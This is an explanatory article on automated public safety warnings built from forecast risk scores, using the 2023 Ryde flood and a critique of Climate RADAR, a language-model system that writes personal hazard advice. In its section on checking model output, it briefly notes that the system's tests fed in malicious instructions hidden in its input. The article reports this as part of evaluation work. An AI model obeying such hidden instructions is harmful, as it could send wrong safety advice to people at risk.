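# Automated safety advice to the public based on forecast risk scores

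## How a forecast becomes an instruction

Automated safety advice is guidance about a hazard that a computer system sends to the public, or drafts for an official to send, based on a forecast. Emergency agencies, weather services, health services and technology companies run such systems for floods, storms, heat, earthquakes, fires and infectious disease. Most of these systems reduce the forecast to a risk index, a single number or level that sums up how dangerous the forecast conditions are for one place and time. When the index reaches a preset alert threshold, the system sends or drafts a message that states the protective action people should take, such as taking cover, leaving or staying indoors.

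These systems can send needless alerts, which waste people's time, disturb their sleep and erode some of their trust, or they can send a necessary alert late or not at all, which can lead to deaths. Having a person approve each alert does not prevent both errors, since people approve bad alerts and hold back good ones. Following a single warning from the instruments to the household that receives it helps show where the errors arise.

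### One night in Ryde

Early on 25 October 2023, heavy rain flooded Ryde, a town on the Isle of Wight off the south coast of England. Water entered 107 properties, according to a council report cited in the BBC's *Flood-hit town 'still awaits answers' one year on* (2024). Officers at the Environment Agency, which issues flood warnings in England, were on duty all night and kept logs. *Ryde Flood Investigation* (Freestone and Christianou, 2025), a review the agency commissioned from the consultancy JBA, uses those logs to reconstruct the night almost minute by minute.

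Gauges across England measure river levels, and the Environment Agency combines the readings with weather forecasts and river models to produce a forecast for each location, according to its *Major strategy milestone achieved as flood warning service expands* (2023). Nobody can predict rain exactly, so the Met Office, the national weather service, produces many forecasts to cover a range of outcomes. A model called Grid-to-Grid then divides the country into one-kilometre squares and estimates the river flow and the probability of flooding in each, according to UKCEH, the hydrology research centre that developed it. For Ryde, on the morning of 24 October, the forecast was 30 mm of rain across the area and 60 mm in isolated spots. The officers planned around 30 mm as their "reasonable worst case".

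The next step is the risk index. The Flood Forecasting Centre, which the agency and the Met Office run together, gives every local authority area a flood risk level each day. Its *Flood Guidance Statement* sets four levels of likelihood against four levels of impact in a grid, and each cell has a colour from green to red. Only one of the sixteen cells is red, the one for a high likelihood of severe impacts. Yellow covers situations as different as probable minor flooding, possible significant flooding, and severe flooding that is "possible but not expected". A single level is convenient because it leaves out detail, but it also hides these differences. In its own guide, the centre asks readers to look at the combination of likelihood and impact, not the colour.

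The Statement goes to government and emergency responders. For messages to residents, the agency's officers in Ryde used a simpler measure, the water level at local gauges. At 20:00 on the 24th, two duty officers agreed to let software issue warnings automatically when gauges reached their thresholds, but kept the power to remove any message they thought unnecessary. The first rain alarm on the island came at 01:07. At 02:59 an updated forecast showed more rain, and two minutes later the officers asked for flood boards to be fitted in the wall around a recreation ground that doubles as a storage basin for the local stream, Monktonmead Brook. At 03:29 the software issued a Flood Alert for the St John's area of the town.

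At half past three in the morning, Ryde received a Flood Alert, the lowest of the three levels listed in UKCEH's *Flood alerts and warnings*. A Flood Alert means that flooding is possible and tells people to be prepared. A Flood Warning means that flooding is expected and calls for immediate action, and a Severe Flood Warning means danger to life.

The agency sends its messages by text, email and telephone to people who sign up, and it also enrols some households automatically through their phone accounts. According to *Next Service Warning* (2025), a government assessment of the agency's new messaging system, the automatically enrolled households get Flood Warnings and Severe Flood Warnings but not Flood Alerts. Messages can also arrive late. *Floods* (Hardy, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, reports that the agency sent about 890,000 texts, emails and calls during Storm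 Claudia, and that 28 of them were up to an hour and a half late. In Ryde, a delay of an hour and a half would have moved the 03:29 alert to 04:59, twenty minutes before the brook began to spill into the recreation ground.

The last step is for people to act. Duffy (2024), the agency's chief executive, reported in *Advances in flood forecasting* that only around half of those at risk of flooding believe their property is at risk. In Ryde, the agency itself had trouble getting the boards fitted in the gates of the wall. After 03:01 its officers rang the contractor several times but got no reply until 03:52. By about 05:12 each gate had two boards in it, of the five or six it takes. The agency had one emergency team on standby that night, according to the BBC's *Town flooded after delay over barrier, report says*, and one resident, a pregnant nurse, had to dive underwater to escape from her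 basement flat.

The brook peaked at 09:15 at 3.16 metres above the national datum. Under the written procedures, officers were to consider a Flood Warning, the level that calls for immediate action, at 3.2 metres. The review's timeline contains no Flood Warning for the brook, but over a hundred properties flooded. Part of the explanation is that the threshold tracked only the river, while rainwater running off the streets can also flood houses. The 3.2-metre figure also assumed a full set of boards in the wall, but each gate had only two. An alert threshold is valid only under the conditions its designers assumed.

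In Ryde, software alone read the gauges, compared the readings with the thresholds, and issued the alert. The Environment Agency has relied on the same arrangement when short of staff. In an undated notice during a strike, it told residents that its systems would send standard messages with no local information. Some would go out overnight, and some might be sent in error because conditions such as extreme cold can disrupt a gauge. Staff remained responsible for Severe Flood Warnings.

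That exception covers very few messages. In November and December 2024 the agency issued 977 Flood Alerts, 543 Flood Warnings and two Severe Flood Warnings, according to an earlier written answer, *Floods* (Hardy, 2025). A rule that reserves only severe warnings for staff would have left them about one message in 760. The choice makes sense because a mistake in a severe warning could do the most harm, but it also means that the most urgent instruction depends on somebody being on duty. Automation began as a stopgap and is now becoming part of the agency's plans. Duffy listed automatic issuing among the agency's improvements, and the specification for the new messaging system on Contracts Finder, the government's procurement site, includes links to gauges and forecasts "for automated warnings in the future".

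Some steps still need a person. At 3.2 metres, the Ryde procedures require someone to go to the flood wall and check how far the water is below the top. People also have to carry furniture upstairs and choose the threshold that the software applies.

### Estimating, deciding and wording

Turning a forecast into an instruction involves three tasks: estimating the danger, deciding whether people should act, and wording the instruction. People tend to treat these as one task, and then argue about the forecast when they disagree with the decision or the wording.

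The accuracy of an estimate is a question of fact. The forecast for Ryde's area was 7 to 26 mm of rain between midnight and 06:00, but the town's gauge recorded 61.8 mm. A different threshold or wording would not have made the estimate better.

Deciding also involves a value judgement about how much disruption a given chance of harm is worth, and that judgement can go wrong even when the estimate is excellent. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025), by two researchers at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, shows how this happens with a badly built grid of likelihood and severity. If a grid triggers a warning only when a single severity category reaches a 10% chance, a forecast of 9% each for moderate, severe and extreme rain produces no warning, while a forecast of 11% for moderate rain and zero for anything worse produces a Yellow Warning. Yet the first forecast gives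 a 27% chance of at least moderate rain, including a 9% chance of extreme rain.

They propose nesting the categories, so that the forecaster gives a probability for "moderate or worse", then for "severe or worse", then for "extreme". The warning is set at the highest level that any of the three probabilities produces. In their example for Sydney, the forecaster gives a 66% chance of more than 100 mm of rain in a day, then gives probabilities for more than 150 mm and more than 200 mm, and the grid produces an Orange Warning. They also object that without properly defined categories, two forecasters with identical probabilities can issue different warnings, and nobody can check afterwards which of them was right.

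Officials used to keep the task of wording messages for themselves. A duty officer can add that a particular road is already under water, but the messages sent during the strike could not include such details. The National Flood Forum's *Flood Forum Responds to Guardian Article About Flood Warnings* (2023) objected to this loss because a message without human interpretation of the local area can misrepresent what is happening there. Large language models, AI systems trained on text to write in ordinary language, can now automate tailored wording too. Climate RADAR, for instance, uses them to turn a composite risk index into personal advice.

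### Hits, misses and false alarms

Checking an alert system's decisions starts with counting how often each of four outcomes occurs, since on any day the system either sends an alert or does not, and the event either happens or does not. Suppose that floods happen on 100 of 10,000 days. The system sends an alert on 90% of the flood days and on 5% of the other 9,900 days.

| | Flood | No flood | Total |
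|---|---|---|---|
| Alert sent | 90 hits | 495 false alarms | 585 |
| No alert | 10 misses | 9,405 quiet days | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The probability of detection is the share of real events for which the system sent an alert, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false alarm ratio is the share of alerts not followed by an event, here 495 out of 585, or 85%. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a simulation study of flood warning, uses the same formulas but calls the probability of detection the "hit rate".

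A system that is wrong on only 5% of quiet days can still have a false alarm ratio of 85% because the two figures have different denominators. The 85% is a share of warnings, while the 5%, often confusingly called the false alarm *rate*, is a share of quiet days. There are 99 quiet days for every flood, so false alarms on even 5% of them far outnumber the hits. If better technology cut the error on quiet days to 1% and kept every hit, there would still be 99 false alarms for every 90 hits, a ratio of 52%. For rare events, a high false alarm ratio is close to unavoidable unless the system misses more of them, and by itself it does not show that anyone set the threshold badly.

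### When a precaution is worth its cost

Whether 85% is too much depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a miss. The standard way to compare the two is the cost-loss rule, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a weather forecasting model, traces to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977).

Say that a precaution costs C whether or not the flood comes, and that it avoids a loss of L if the flood does come. If the probability of a flood is p, then doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L, and acting costs C for certain. Acting is cheaper when p × L is greater than C, that is, when

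p > C / L.

If a precaution costs 1 unit and avoids a loss of 20, the threshold for acting is 1/20, or 5%. Calculating from regret gives the same threshold. A false alarm wastes 1 unit, and a miss leaves the person 19 units worse off than if they had acted, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 19).

In the table, a flood follows 90 of the 585 alerts, or about 15%. That is three times the threshold, so a resident with these costs should act on every alert, even though most will be false alarms. Over the 10,000 days, this resident pays 585 for precautions and loses 200 to the ten missed floods, 785 in all. Someone who never takes precautions loses 2,000.

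Forecasters often put this saving on a scale where 0 is the best result possible using only the event's long-run frequency and 1 is the result of a perfect forecast. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on a six-hour forecasting model for extreme rain, uses this scale to evaluate its model. A perfect flood forecast would cost our resident 100 units, for one precaution per flood. The alert system therefore saves 1,215 of a possible 1,900 units, a score of 0.64, which is respectable given that 85% of its alerts are false alarms.

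Whether an alert is worth acting on depends on the costs. If the avoidable loss is 5 units instead of 20, the threshold rises to 20%, and a 15% chance no longer justifies acting. With the same forecasts and alerts, acting on every alert would now cost 635 units, against 500 for doing nothing. For this reason, *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026), a study of when to close a bridge, treats its threshold as conditional on its assumed costs. The more weight the method gives a collapse relative to traffic delays, the sooner the bridge closes and the more false alarms there are. Because a collapse usually costs far more than a traffic jam, the method raises the alarm while the chance of failure is still fairly low.

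### When 10% does not mean 10%

All of this assumes that the stated probability is correct. A system is well calibrated if events happen as often as its stated probabilities imply. For example, about one in ten of the occasions it rates at 10% should end in a flood. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states this condition explicitly, describing the cost-loss threshold as the best one for a perfectly calibrated forecast.

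Suppose a system rates the risk of flooding at 10% on 1,000 occasions, with the same costs as before. Since 10% is above the 5% threshold, people take precautions every time and spend 1,000 units in total. If the rating is right, there are 100 floods, the precautions prevent 2,000 units of loss, and people are 1,000 units better off overall. If the true rate is 3%, there are only 30 floods, the precautions prevent 600 units of loss, and people are 400 units worse off than if they had ignored the system.

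The opposite error, underestimating the risk, does at least as much harm. If the system rates 1,000 occasions at 3% when the true risk is 10%, nobody acts, 100 floods occur, and people lose 2,000 units instead of the 1,000 they would have spent on precautions. This error is much harder to notice because it produces no false alarms for people to complain about.

Miscalibration does harm only when the stated and true probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If the system puts the chance at 10% and the truth is 6%, acting is still correct and saves 200 units over the 1,000 occasions. An agency can also correct for a consistent error. If it knows that its "10%" has meant 3% in the past, it can read it as 3%. Problems arise when people apply the rule as if the forecast were reliable, whether or not it is, which *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) calls taking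 the forecast "at face value".

A model can get a good published score even if its probabilities are badly off. *MW-Nowcast* tries every available probability threshold at each cost-loss ratio and reports the best result. The road-icing study does much the same and warns that the result is a maximum potential value, which a particular operating threshold may not reach. Choosing the best threshold afterwards corrects for errors in the probabilities, but an agency that sends alerts has to set its threshold beforehand.

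Not every official forecast aims to be calibrated. The Flood Guidance Statement presents the reasonable worst case, and the Flood Forecasting Centre tells users that real events will often be milder. This suits a planner who needs pumps on standby, but it would mislead anyone who used the ratings as best estimates in the cost-loss rule. Events can still be worse than forecast, as happened when 61.8 mm of rain fell in Ryde.

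### What the rule leaves out

The rule has one C and one L, which assumes that the person who takes the precaution also gets the benefit. With public alerts, an agency sends the message and other people do the work. The National Flood Forum says this can mean shifting heavy furniture, moving vulnerable relatives and getting animals to safety. It describes the effort as physically and mentally exhausting, and traumatic when the risk was much smaller than the message implied. The agency's budget includes none of this. An agency that is blamed for misses but bears none of the burden of false alarms has a reason to set its threshold too low, though one that answers to shopkeepers or commuters may have a reason to set it too high.

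Protective action can itself kill people, as when frail patients are moved or people drive at night through rising water. The threshold for advising people to leave then depends on the expected deaths from both staying and leaving. Suppose, with invented figures, that a flood kills one in 1,000 of those who stay, and that leaving kills one in 100,000. Leaving saves lives on balance once the chance of a flood passes 1%. For hospital patients, if the journey kills one in 2,000, the threshold is 50%. When the chance of a flood is between those thresholds, a single instruction to everyone will be wrong for one of the groups. The right instruction also depends on timing, since "Leave now" may be good advice at midnight but dangerous at 4 a.m., when the roads are under water.

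The rule also assumes that each alert has no effect on how people respond to the next. Suppose that half of the people in the worked example stop responding after a run of false alarms. Average spending on precautions falls, but people now face an average of 45 of the 90 correctly predicted floods unprepared, and the average total cost over the 10,000 days rises from 785 units to about 1,390. If people behave this way, a false alarm costs more than 1 unit, and the threshold should be higher than 5%. *Socio-meteorology* accounts for this with a broader measure, which divides the total losses over 1,000 simulated years with a warning system by the losses over the same years without one.

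### Trusting a system too much or too little

Over-reliance means acting on a system's advice more than its accuracy warrants. An official over-relies on software by letting it run on a night when its gauges are known to freeze. A member of the public does so by assuming that no message means no danger. In the worked example, a day without an alert still has about a 1 in 940 chance of a flood, which is low enough to ignore on most days but not when there is water in the street.

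Automation bias is a form of over-reliance in which a person overlooks or discounts evidence that contradicts an automated recommendation. The officers in Ryde had a webcam, which they used to check that the pumps were running. If an officer saw a stream over its banks on such a camera, but withheld a warning because the screen showed no threshold crossed, that would be automation bias. Without the camera, the officer would have no contradicting evidence to discount, so withholding the warning would be over-reliance but not automation bias.

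Warning fatigue, also called the cry-wolf effect, is a weaker response to alerts after many alerts or false alarms. Agencies that worry about it have a reason to issue fewer alerts. In the worked example, which covers 10,000 days, or a little over 27 years, a resident would get about 21 alerts a year, and 18 of them would be false. Storm warnings have provided a good deal of evidence on whether forecasters and households actually behave in these ways.

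### Where people can step in

Oversight of an automated alert can come at three points: before the message goes out, just after, or once the event is over.

Under human approval, the traditional arrangement, no alert goes out until an authorised person releases it. The agency's duty officers normally draft and issue flood warnings themselves, and they kept responsibility for Severe Flood Warnings even during the strike. The case for approval is strongest when a message reaches everyone at once. The UK's Emergency Alerts system, which can reach anyone with a mobile phone in a chosen area, carried its first flood message in the early hours of 23 May 2024, for two places south of Carlisle. Human approval can prevent a frozen gauge from triggering such a message by mistake. But approval takes time, and it works only if the right person is awake, reachable and willing to decide. The Ryde officers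 spent 51 minutes trying to get one contractor to respond.

The alternative is to send the message without delay and keep the power to stop or correct it, as the two officers agreed at 20:00. But people may act before a correction arrives, and the officers who hold that power are busiest when alerts are most frequent. The flood warning officer in Ryde was also handling rain alarms, forecast updates and a discussion about pumps. Approving and withdrawing messages can both remove false alarms, but because they only act on messages the software has produced, neither helps when it fails to raise an alert. Catching those cases requires someone who watches the river independently and is free to issue their own warning.

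Reviews can catch both kinds of error afterwards, but too late to help the people already flooded. In Ryde, the agency's own review found that the forecasts had badly underpredicted the rain, according to the local news site OnTheWight. The Isle of Wight Council's *Section 19 flood investigation* (2024) estimated that a flood of that size happens once in 144 to 189 years. Freestone and Christianou's review, published 21 months after the event, found that fitting only two boards at two of the three gates had departed from the plan but probably made little difference.

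An event that rare provides little evidence for changing a threshold, and a series of smaller floods provides more. After Storm Babet, which struck in the same month as the Ryde flood, the agency reconsidered the river levels that trigger warnings for some communities in Derbyshire and adjusted the one for the village of Breaston based on what residents told it, according to Derbyshire County Council's *Section 8 post event response and recovery*. It also sent officers around the county to gather information on individual floods. This fieldwork matters because the agency can find false alarms by checking the messages it sent, but it has to ask residents to find the floods it failed to warn about.

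## Climate RADAR, a language model that turns a risk index into personal advice

In Ryde, software compared gauge readings with thresholds and sent the same alert to everyone on the list for that area. Climate RADAR estimates the risk from floods and heatwaves, decides who should get a message, and has a large language model write advice for each recipient. Geunsik Lim described the system in a preprint published in January 2026. Lim tried it in a study with 52 participants and in a pilot with a municipality. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT and its National Information Society Agency supported the project through a contest for digital services.

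Agencies have usually judged their warnings by speed and reach, but Lim objects that people often receive a warning and do nothing. Research going back to a 1990 report by Mileti and Sorensen suggests that people are more likely to act if a message is specific, credible and clear about their own situation. "Heavy rain is possible in your region" leaves the tenant of a basement flat to work out what to do, whereas "Go up to the first floor now and leave the car" gives specific instructions. Climate RADAR therefore has separate versions for residents, volunteers and municipal staff, and Lim measures its success by how many people do what it recommends.

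### Four inputs, one score

The system's risk index is a weighted sum:

R = αH + βE + γV + δS

H is the hazard, or how severe the forecast flood or heat is. E is exposure, the people and property in its path. V is vulnerability, which is higher where residents are frail or would struggle to get away. S is social signals from the area. The Greek letters are weights that set how much each input counts.

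Lim estimates the weights with a Bayesian hierarchical model. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for each weight and narrows it as data come in. A hierarchical model estimates the weights for each group, such as a district, partly from that group's data and partly from the pattern across all groups, which helps where a district has had few floods. This produces a range of likely values for each weight, and therefore for R. The system can use the width of R's range as a measure of its uncertainty.

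Here is an invented example with two districts, in which every input runs from 0 to 1 and the alert threshold is 0.5.

| Input | Weight | Riverside | Old Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard (H) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Exposure (E) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Vulnerability (V) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Social signals (S) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Risk index (R) | | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The extra inputs give Old Town the higher score even though the forecast flood there is milder, because more of its residents are frail. Suppose the data only narrow the hazard weight to between 0.3 and 0.5. Old Town's score then lies between 0.52 and 0.62, so its residents get a message at any weight in that range. Riverside's score lies between 0.44 and 0.60, so whether its residents get one depends on the exact weight, which nobody knows.

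Adding the inputs together causes a bigger problem. On a dry day, with H at zero, Old Town still scores 0.37 from its other three inputs. A thinly populated farming district facing a severe flood, with H at 0.9, E at 0.1 and zero for the rest, scores 0.38. The index therefore barely distinguishes a district with no flood from one with a severe flood. Multiplying the hazard by the other inputs would fix this, because a district with no hazard would score zero. Sending messages only when H passes some minimum would also fix it.

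If the social signals (S) include posts from residents, S can fall to zero when a flood cuts the power, so a low value is weak evidence of safety.

Wildfire data offer some support for Lim's extra inputs, but also a reason to doubt that one number can represent them all. Caron, Noura and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of Concept*, examined the daily danger index that firefighters use in the Alpes-Maritimes, the French department around Nice. The index runs from 0 to 4 and depends mainly on weather and dryness. It correlated fairly weakly with the number of fires, the time crews spent on them and the number of vehicles they used. In one urban zone, the index was often high although the fire service had relatively little to do. The index does not account for population or land cover, and Lim's E and V could supply some of that information.

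Caron and colleagues conclude that a single indicator cannot represent wildfire risk, and they forecast four quantities separately. A language model is meant to turn the forecasts into a report for the fire service. This works for fire officers, who have time to weigh the figures against each other. A resident in an emergency needs one instruction, so a public system has to combine the figures at some stage.

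R is not a probability, whatever the weights, so a score of 0.57 does not mean a 57% chance of flooding. Nobody can use the score in the cost-loss rule without first checking how often floods follow that score.

### Checking what the model writes

Language models can write fluent advice that is wrong, so Lim puts four checks between the model and the recipient. A policy filter blocks text that breaks preset rules. For example, a city might forbid the model to order evacuations if only the mayor can do so. The system also tags each message with its uncertainty and tests its meaning for consistency, which ought to catch contradictory instructions, such as to stay upstairs and to walk to a shelter. Finally, it compares the message with the risk estimate, which should block a message that there is nothing to worry about when the index is high.

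When confidence falls below a preset level, or the text breaks a rule, the system hands the decision to a municipal operator. The operator also receives a record of the model version, where the data came from and how uncertain the estimate is.

Comparing each message with the risk estimate is the best of these defences against false reassurance, meaning advice that implies there is no danger while an official alert is in force. The comparison fails when the estimate is wrong. In Ryde, a mild message would have passed because it matched the mild forecast. A city using such a system would benefit from also checking each message against official alerts, because the system's index may be low even when the weather service has issued a warning.

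Lim does not report how often the checks work, which is what a city would most want to know about a system whose main novelty is letting a language model give safety advice. The paper describes tests that feed the system deliberate faults, including malicious instructions hidden in its input, messages that switch between languages, late or missing data, and changes of model version. For each fault, the tests were meant to record how often the system reached one of its limits, called an operator or successfully withdrew a message, but the evaluation includes none of these rates. It also omits how many bad messages the model wrote and what share of them the checks stopped.

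### Limits on sending

Lim also sets "safety budgets", which limit the damage a mistaken message can do. In the first two minutes, the system notifies at most 20% of the people at risk, then notifies more people as its confidence grows and other evidence supports the warning. If the estimated risk drops below a set level, it withdraws or corrects the message within three minutes. Elderly people and people with limited mobility get at most two alerts an hour, to avoid warning fatigue. A language quota requires 95% coverage in each district and at least the three most common languages. A human operator must approve citywide sirens and shelter openings, and the system logs the operator's reasons.

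With 10,000 people at risk, the first limit means that 2,000 get the message early and 8,000 wait. If somebody spots a mistake in those two minutes, the 8,000 never see it. A two-minute delay hardly matters in a heatwave, but in a flash flood it could matter a great deal to someone driving towards an underpass. It would therefore make sense to send the message first to the people in the most danger.

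The three-minute correction looks fairly useful. The median response time in Lim's trial was 11.7 minutes, so a correction that arrived three minutes after a bad message would reach most recipients before they acted. But the system corrects a message only after its own risk estimate falls, and if new data take an hour to lower that estimate, people will already be on the road.

These rules mostly guard against alarming people needlessly. None covers a message that turns out to be too mild, for example by requiring a stronger one within three minutes. The cap on alerts to elderly people could even block an urgent warning. Suppose an elderly man gets an alert at 14:00 telling him to pack, and another at 14:20 telling him to walk to a school across the river. If the bridge floods at 14:40, the cap prevents a third alert until 15:00. Limiting repeated reminders is sensible, but the cap needs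 an exception for changed instructions.

### When the system may act alone

Under Lim's rule, the system can send targeted notifications, suggest routes or move supplies into position in advance without an operator if three conditions hold. Its uncertainty must not exceed a set limit. The potential harm, calculated as the number of people exposed multiplied by the severity of the hazard, must also be within a limit. Finally, enough of the safety budget must remain, for example in the number of messages the system may still send. If any condition fails, the system passes the decision to an operator.

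In a hypothetical case, severity runs from 1 to 5 and the limit on h is 6,000. A flood of severity 3 that threatens 1,500 people gives an h of 4,500, so the system sends its advice at once. If the same flood threatens 5,000 people, h is 15,000, and the system holds the advice for a person to review.

The rule treats h, which measures the harm the hazard could do, as if it measured the harm a wrong message could do. The argument for the rule is that a mistaken message to 5,000 people does more harm than one to 1,500, but the same is true of a late message. The harm from a wrong message also depends on the instruction. Telling 5,000 people to move upstairs takes each of them a few minutes, even if the flood never comes, whereas telling them to drive out of town at night could kill some of them. A better rule would weigh the burden and risk of the particular instruction against the loss it could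 prevent, as the cost-loss rule does, and let the system send reversible advice that demands little of people even when the hazard is severe.

Uncertainty has a similar effect, because forecasts of fast floods are often least certain at the start, when advice would help most. So the system acts fastest in small, predictable events and waits for a person in large, uncertain ones. Lim's decision flow either acts or hands over to an operator, but it doesn't specify what to do if the operator doesn't answer. The officers in Ryde got no answer when they rang their contractor. A city could approve a cautious message in advance, to be sent if nobody responds within five minutes.

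It is also unclear how much of this rule was in use during the trial, because Lim describes it in one place as part of the study and in another as a direction for future versions. The results below are therefore weak evidence of how well the system would work without an operator.

### What the trial measured

Lim tested Climate RADAR on flash floods and heatwaves using computer replays of past events, the municipal pilot, and a user study that included elderly people and migrants.

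| Outcome | Dashboard | Climate RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Took the recommended protective action | 41.9% | 79.4% |
| Response time | 20.3 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.38 | 4.41 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 58.7 | 41.2 |
| Usability (higher is better) | 64.1 | 77.3 |

The 95% confidence interval for the rise in protective action is 28 to 44 percentage points. Even a 28-point rise would be a large improvement if it also occurred in a real emergency.

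Lim compared Climate RADAR with a workflow built on Prometheus and Grafana, tools that engineers use to monitor computer systems. Cities do not normally warn residents by showing them a monitoring dashboard. A fairer comparison would be with a short text message, written by a person, with a clear instruction. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the language model and how much from telling people what to do. Lim also planned to remove the risk model, the checks and the coordinating software one at a time to see what each contributed, but the results tables do not include the outcome.

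Some of Lim's other results suggest that simple measures are quite effective. In interviews, participants had complained of unfamiliar words and shelters they could not find. When Lim simplified the terminology and added pictograms, the share of elderly participants who acted rose from 63% to 71%. Adding step-by-step directions to a shelter brought it to 75%. A city could print pictograms and directions on a leaflet without using a language model.

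The results for action and speed may also overlap. When comparing groups of participants, Lim counted an action only if the person took it within 15 minutes. If the headline figure uses the same cut-off, someone who left home after 16 minutes counts as not having acted. The median response with the dashboard was 20.3 minutes, so much of the rise from 41.9% to 79.4% could come from people who would have acted anyway, only later. Acting sooner is still valuable in a flash flood, but the table would then show that benefit twice, once as more people acting and once as faster responses.

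### Whether the advice was right

Lim reports how often people followed the system's recommendations, but not how often the recommendations were wrong or how harmful the errors were. Suppose, hypothetically, that the system gives wrong advice to 100 out of every 1,000 people. At the dashboard's compliance rate, 42 of them would follow it. At Climate RADAR's rate, 79 would. The number of people following good advice would also rise, from 377 to 715, and for most hazards that benefit would outweigh the harm. But if the wrong advice is to stay in a basement during a flood, the harm to the extra 37 people could outweigh the benefit to many people who moved their furniture in time. Whether higher compliance helps overall therefore depends on how often the advice is wrong and how harmful the errors are.

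Lim counts the rise in trust from 3.38 to 4.41 as a success, but more trust is good only if the advice is reliable. If the advice is often wrong, the rise is over-reliance. Researchers could tell the two apart by including some faulty advice in a safe simulation and seeing whether participants notice. The system has helped participants judge advice if they trust good messages more and bad ones less, but it has made them easier to mislead if they trust every message more. The trial measured only short-term trust, and Lim leaves the effect of repeated alerts, including fatigue, to later studies.

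In the test that Lim calls calibration, a reliability curve compares the predicted risk with how often people acted, not with how often a flood or heatwave followed. The results table shows the expected calibration error, the average gap between prediction and outcome, falling from 0.14 to 0.06, which looks like a marked improvement.

People's behaviour is worth measuring, but it cannot show whether a forecast was right. If the index stands at 0.8 on 100 days, 80% of people act each time, and a flood comes on 10 of those days, the system looks perfect on a curve of risk against action, even though the flood risk should have been 10%. The system's own messages also influence whether people act, so a persuasive message about a flood that never comes would improve the score.

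Historical records can show whether a flood or heatwave occurred, so Lim could have used the replays of past events to run the missing test, counting hits, misses and false alarms. The results include neither a probability of detection nor a false alarm ratio.

### Numbers that do not quite fit

A second table in the evaluation shows how the gap between groups narrowed. At its baseline, 78% of all participants took the recommended action, compared with 41.9% in the main table. "Baseline" there probably means Climate RADAR before the changes to wording and directions. But the gap at that baseline is 0.15, which is also the gap for the dashboard in the main table. Either the two gaps happened to be equal or the main table mixes two different baselines in one column. The final gap also differs, at 0.05 in one table and 0.07 in the other. According to the caption, the values "illustrate gap closure",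 so they may not be measurements.

The precision is also hard to explain. Lim puts the reduction in the gap at 8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 4 to 11. If each of 52 people had given one yes-or-no result, and half were in the disadvantaged group, the margin of error on the gap alone would have been about 25 points either way. An interval as narrow as Lim's would need many trials per person or a lot of extra data from the pilot. A note in the table attributes the action rate to the pilot and the controlled study together, but the table doesn't give the number of people in the pilot.

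Some smaller points are also unclear. Lim lists people with disabilities among the groups to compare, but the table has columns only for elderly people and recent migrants. The paper describes calibrating the system separately for each group as already in place, but later lists adjusting thresholds by group as future work. The calibration row gives the fall from 0.14 to 0.06 as 0.07, which looks like an error but could just be rounding.

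The gains may still be real, but a city should not plan around a figure like 79.4% until somebody else has reproduced it. Lim says the scripts and instructions for assembling the data are public, which should make replication possible, but no replication or independent review seems to have appeared yet.

### Does the EU class it as high-risk?

Lim presents Climate RADAR as ready to comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and says the Act classifies disaster-management decision systems as high-risk. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers and users must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Lim matches each of these requirements to a feature of the system.

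The statement about the law is too broad. The Act lists high-risk uses in *Annex III* (available at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The relevant entry, point 5(d), covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatch, or triage patients in emergency healthcare. Another entry covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Neither mentions warnings to the public. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive, so resembling a listed use is not enough to make a use high-risk. The Commission would have to add it by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

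In the Commission's examples for point 5(d), a system that predicts how a wildfire will spread is high-risk if it also triggers the dispatch of crews or clearly recommends where to put them. A system that models the spread of fires, identifies flood-prone areas or monitors weather and earthquakes is not high-risk, provided that nobody intends it to decide when or where to send emergency services. A system that interprets weather data so that commanders can place firefighters or flood barriers in advance counts as a listed use, but the Commission exempts it because it does preparatory work that human analysts and a commander then evaluate and confirm.

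None of these examples involves telling residents what to do, so on the most natural reading, a language model that advises people to leave their homes falls outside point 5(d). That reading could change, because the European Commission cautions that its examples are not exhaustive and that it may update them. The guidelines are also still a draft (European Commission, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, 2026), and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

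Parts of Climate RADAR could still qualify as high-risk, depending on how a city used them. A chatbot that tells a resident to go upstairs seems to be outside the list. But if it also ranked messages such as "the water has reached my bed" for rescue, that would be close to classifying emergency calls. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a mental health chatbot that assesses how urgent people's messages are.

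The exemption for preparatory work depends on people confirming the result, but Lim's autonomy rule would let the system position some resources on its own. If those resources were fire crews or flood barriers, the city would probably lose the exemption. The city couldn't easily avoid this by splitting the system into parts, because the European Commission would assess components that jointly influence a decision as a single system.

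Adding a human approver does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class either. The Commission looks at what a system is for, and its wildfire example is high-risk even though the system only supports staff. Human involvement can still help to show that a task is merely preparatory.

The Act's stated reason for classing emergency dispatch systems as high-risk, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is that they make decisions in situations that are critical for people's lives, health and property. That reason applies at least as well to instructing thousands of people to stay or leave. It is therefore odd that a tool for dispatching three fire engines is high-risk but one for telling a whole town to stay indoors apparently is not. One possible defence is that residents can ignore advice, whereas callers cannot choose where an ambulance goes. But Lim built Climate RADAR to make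 people less likely to ignore advice, which weakens that defence to the extent that it succeeds.

### What human oversight would require

If a version of the system did count as high-risk, Article 14 of the Act would apply. It requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system.

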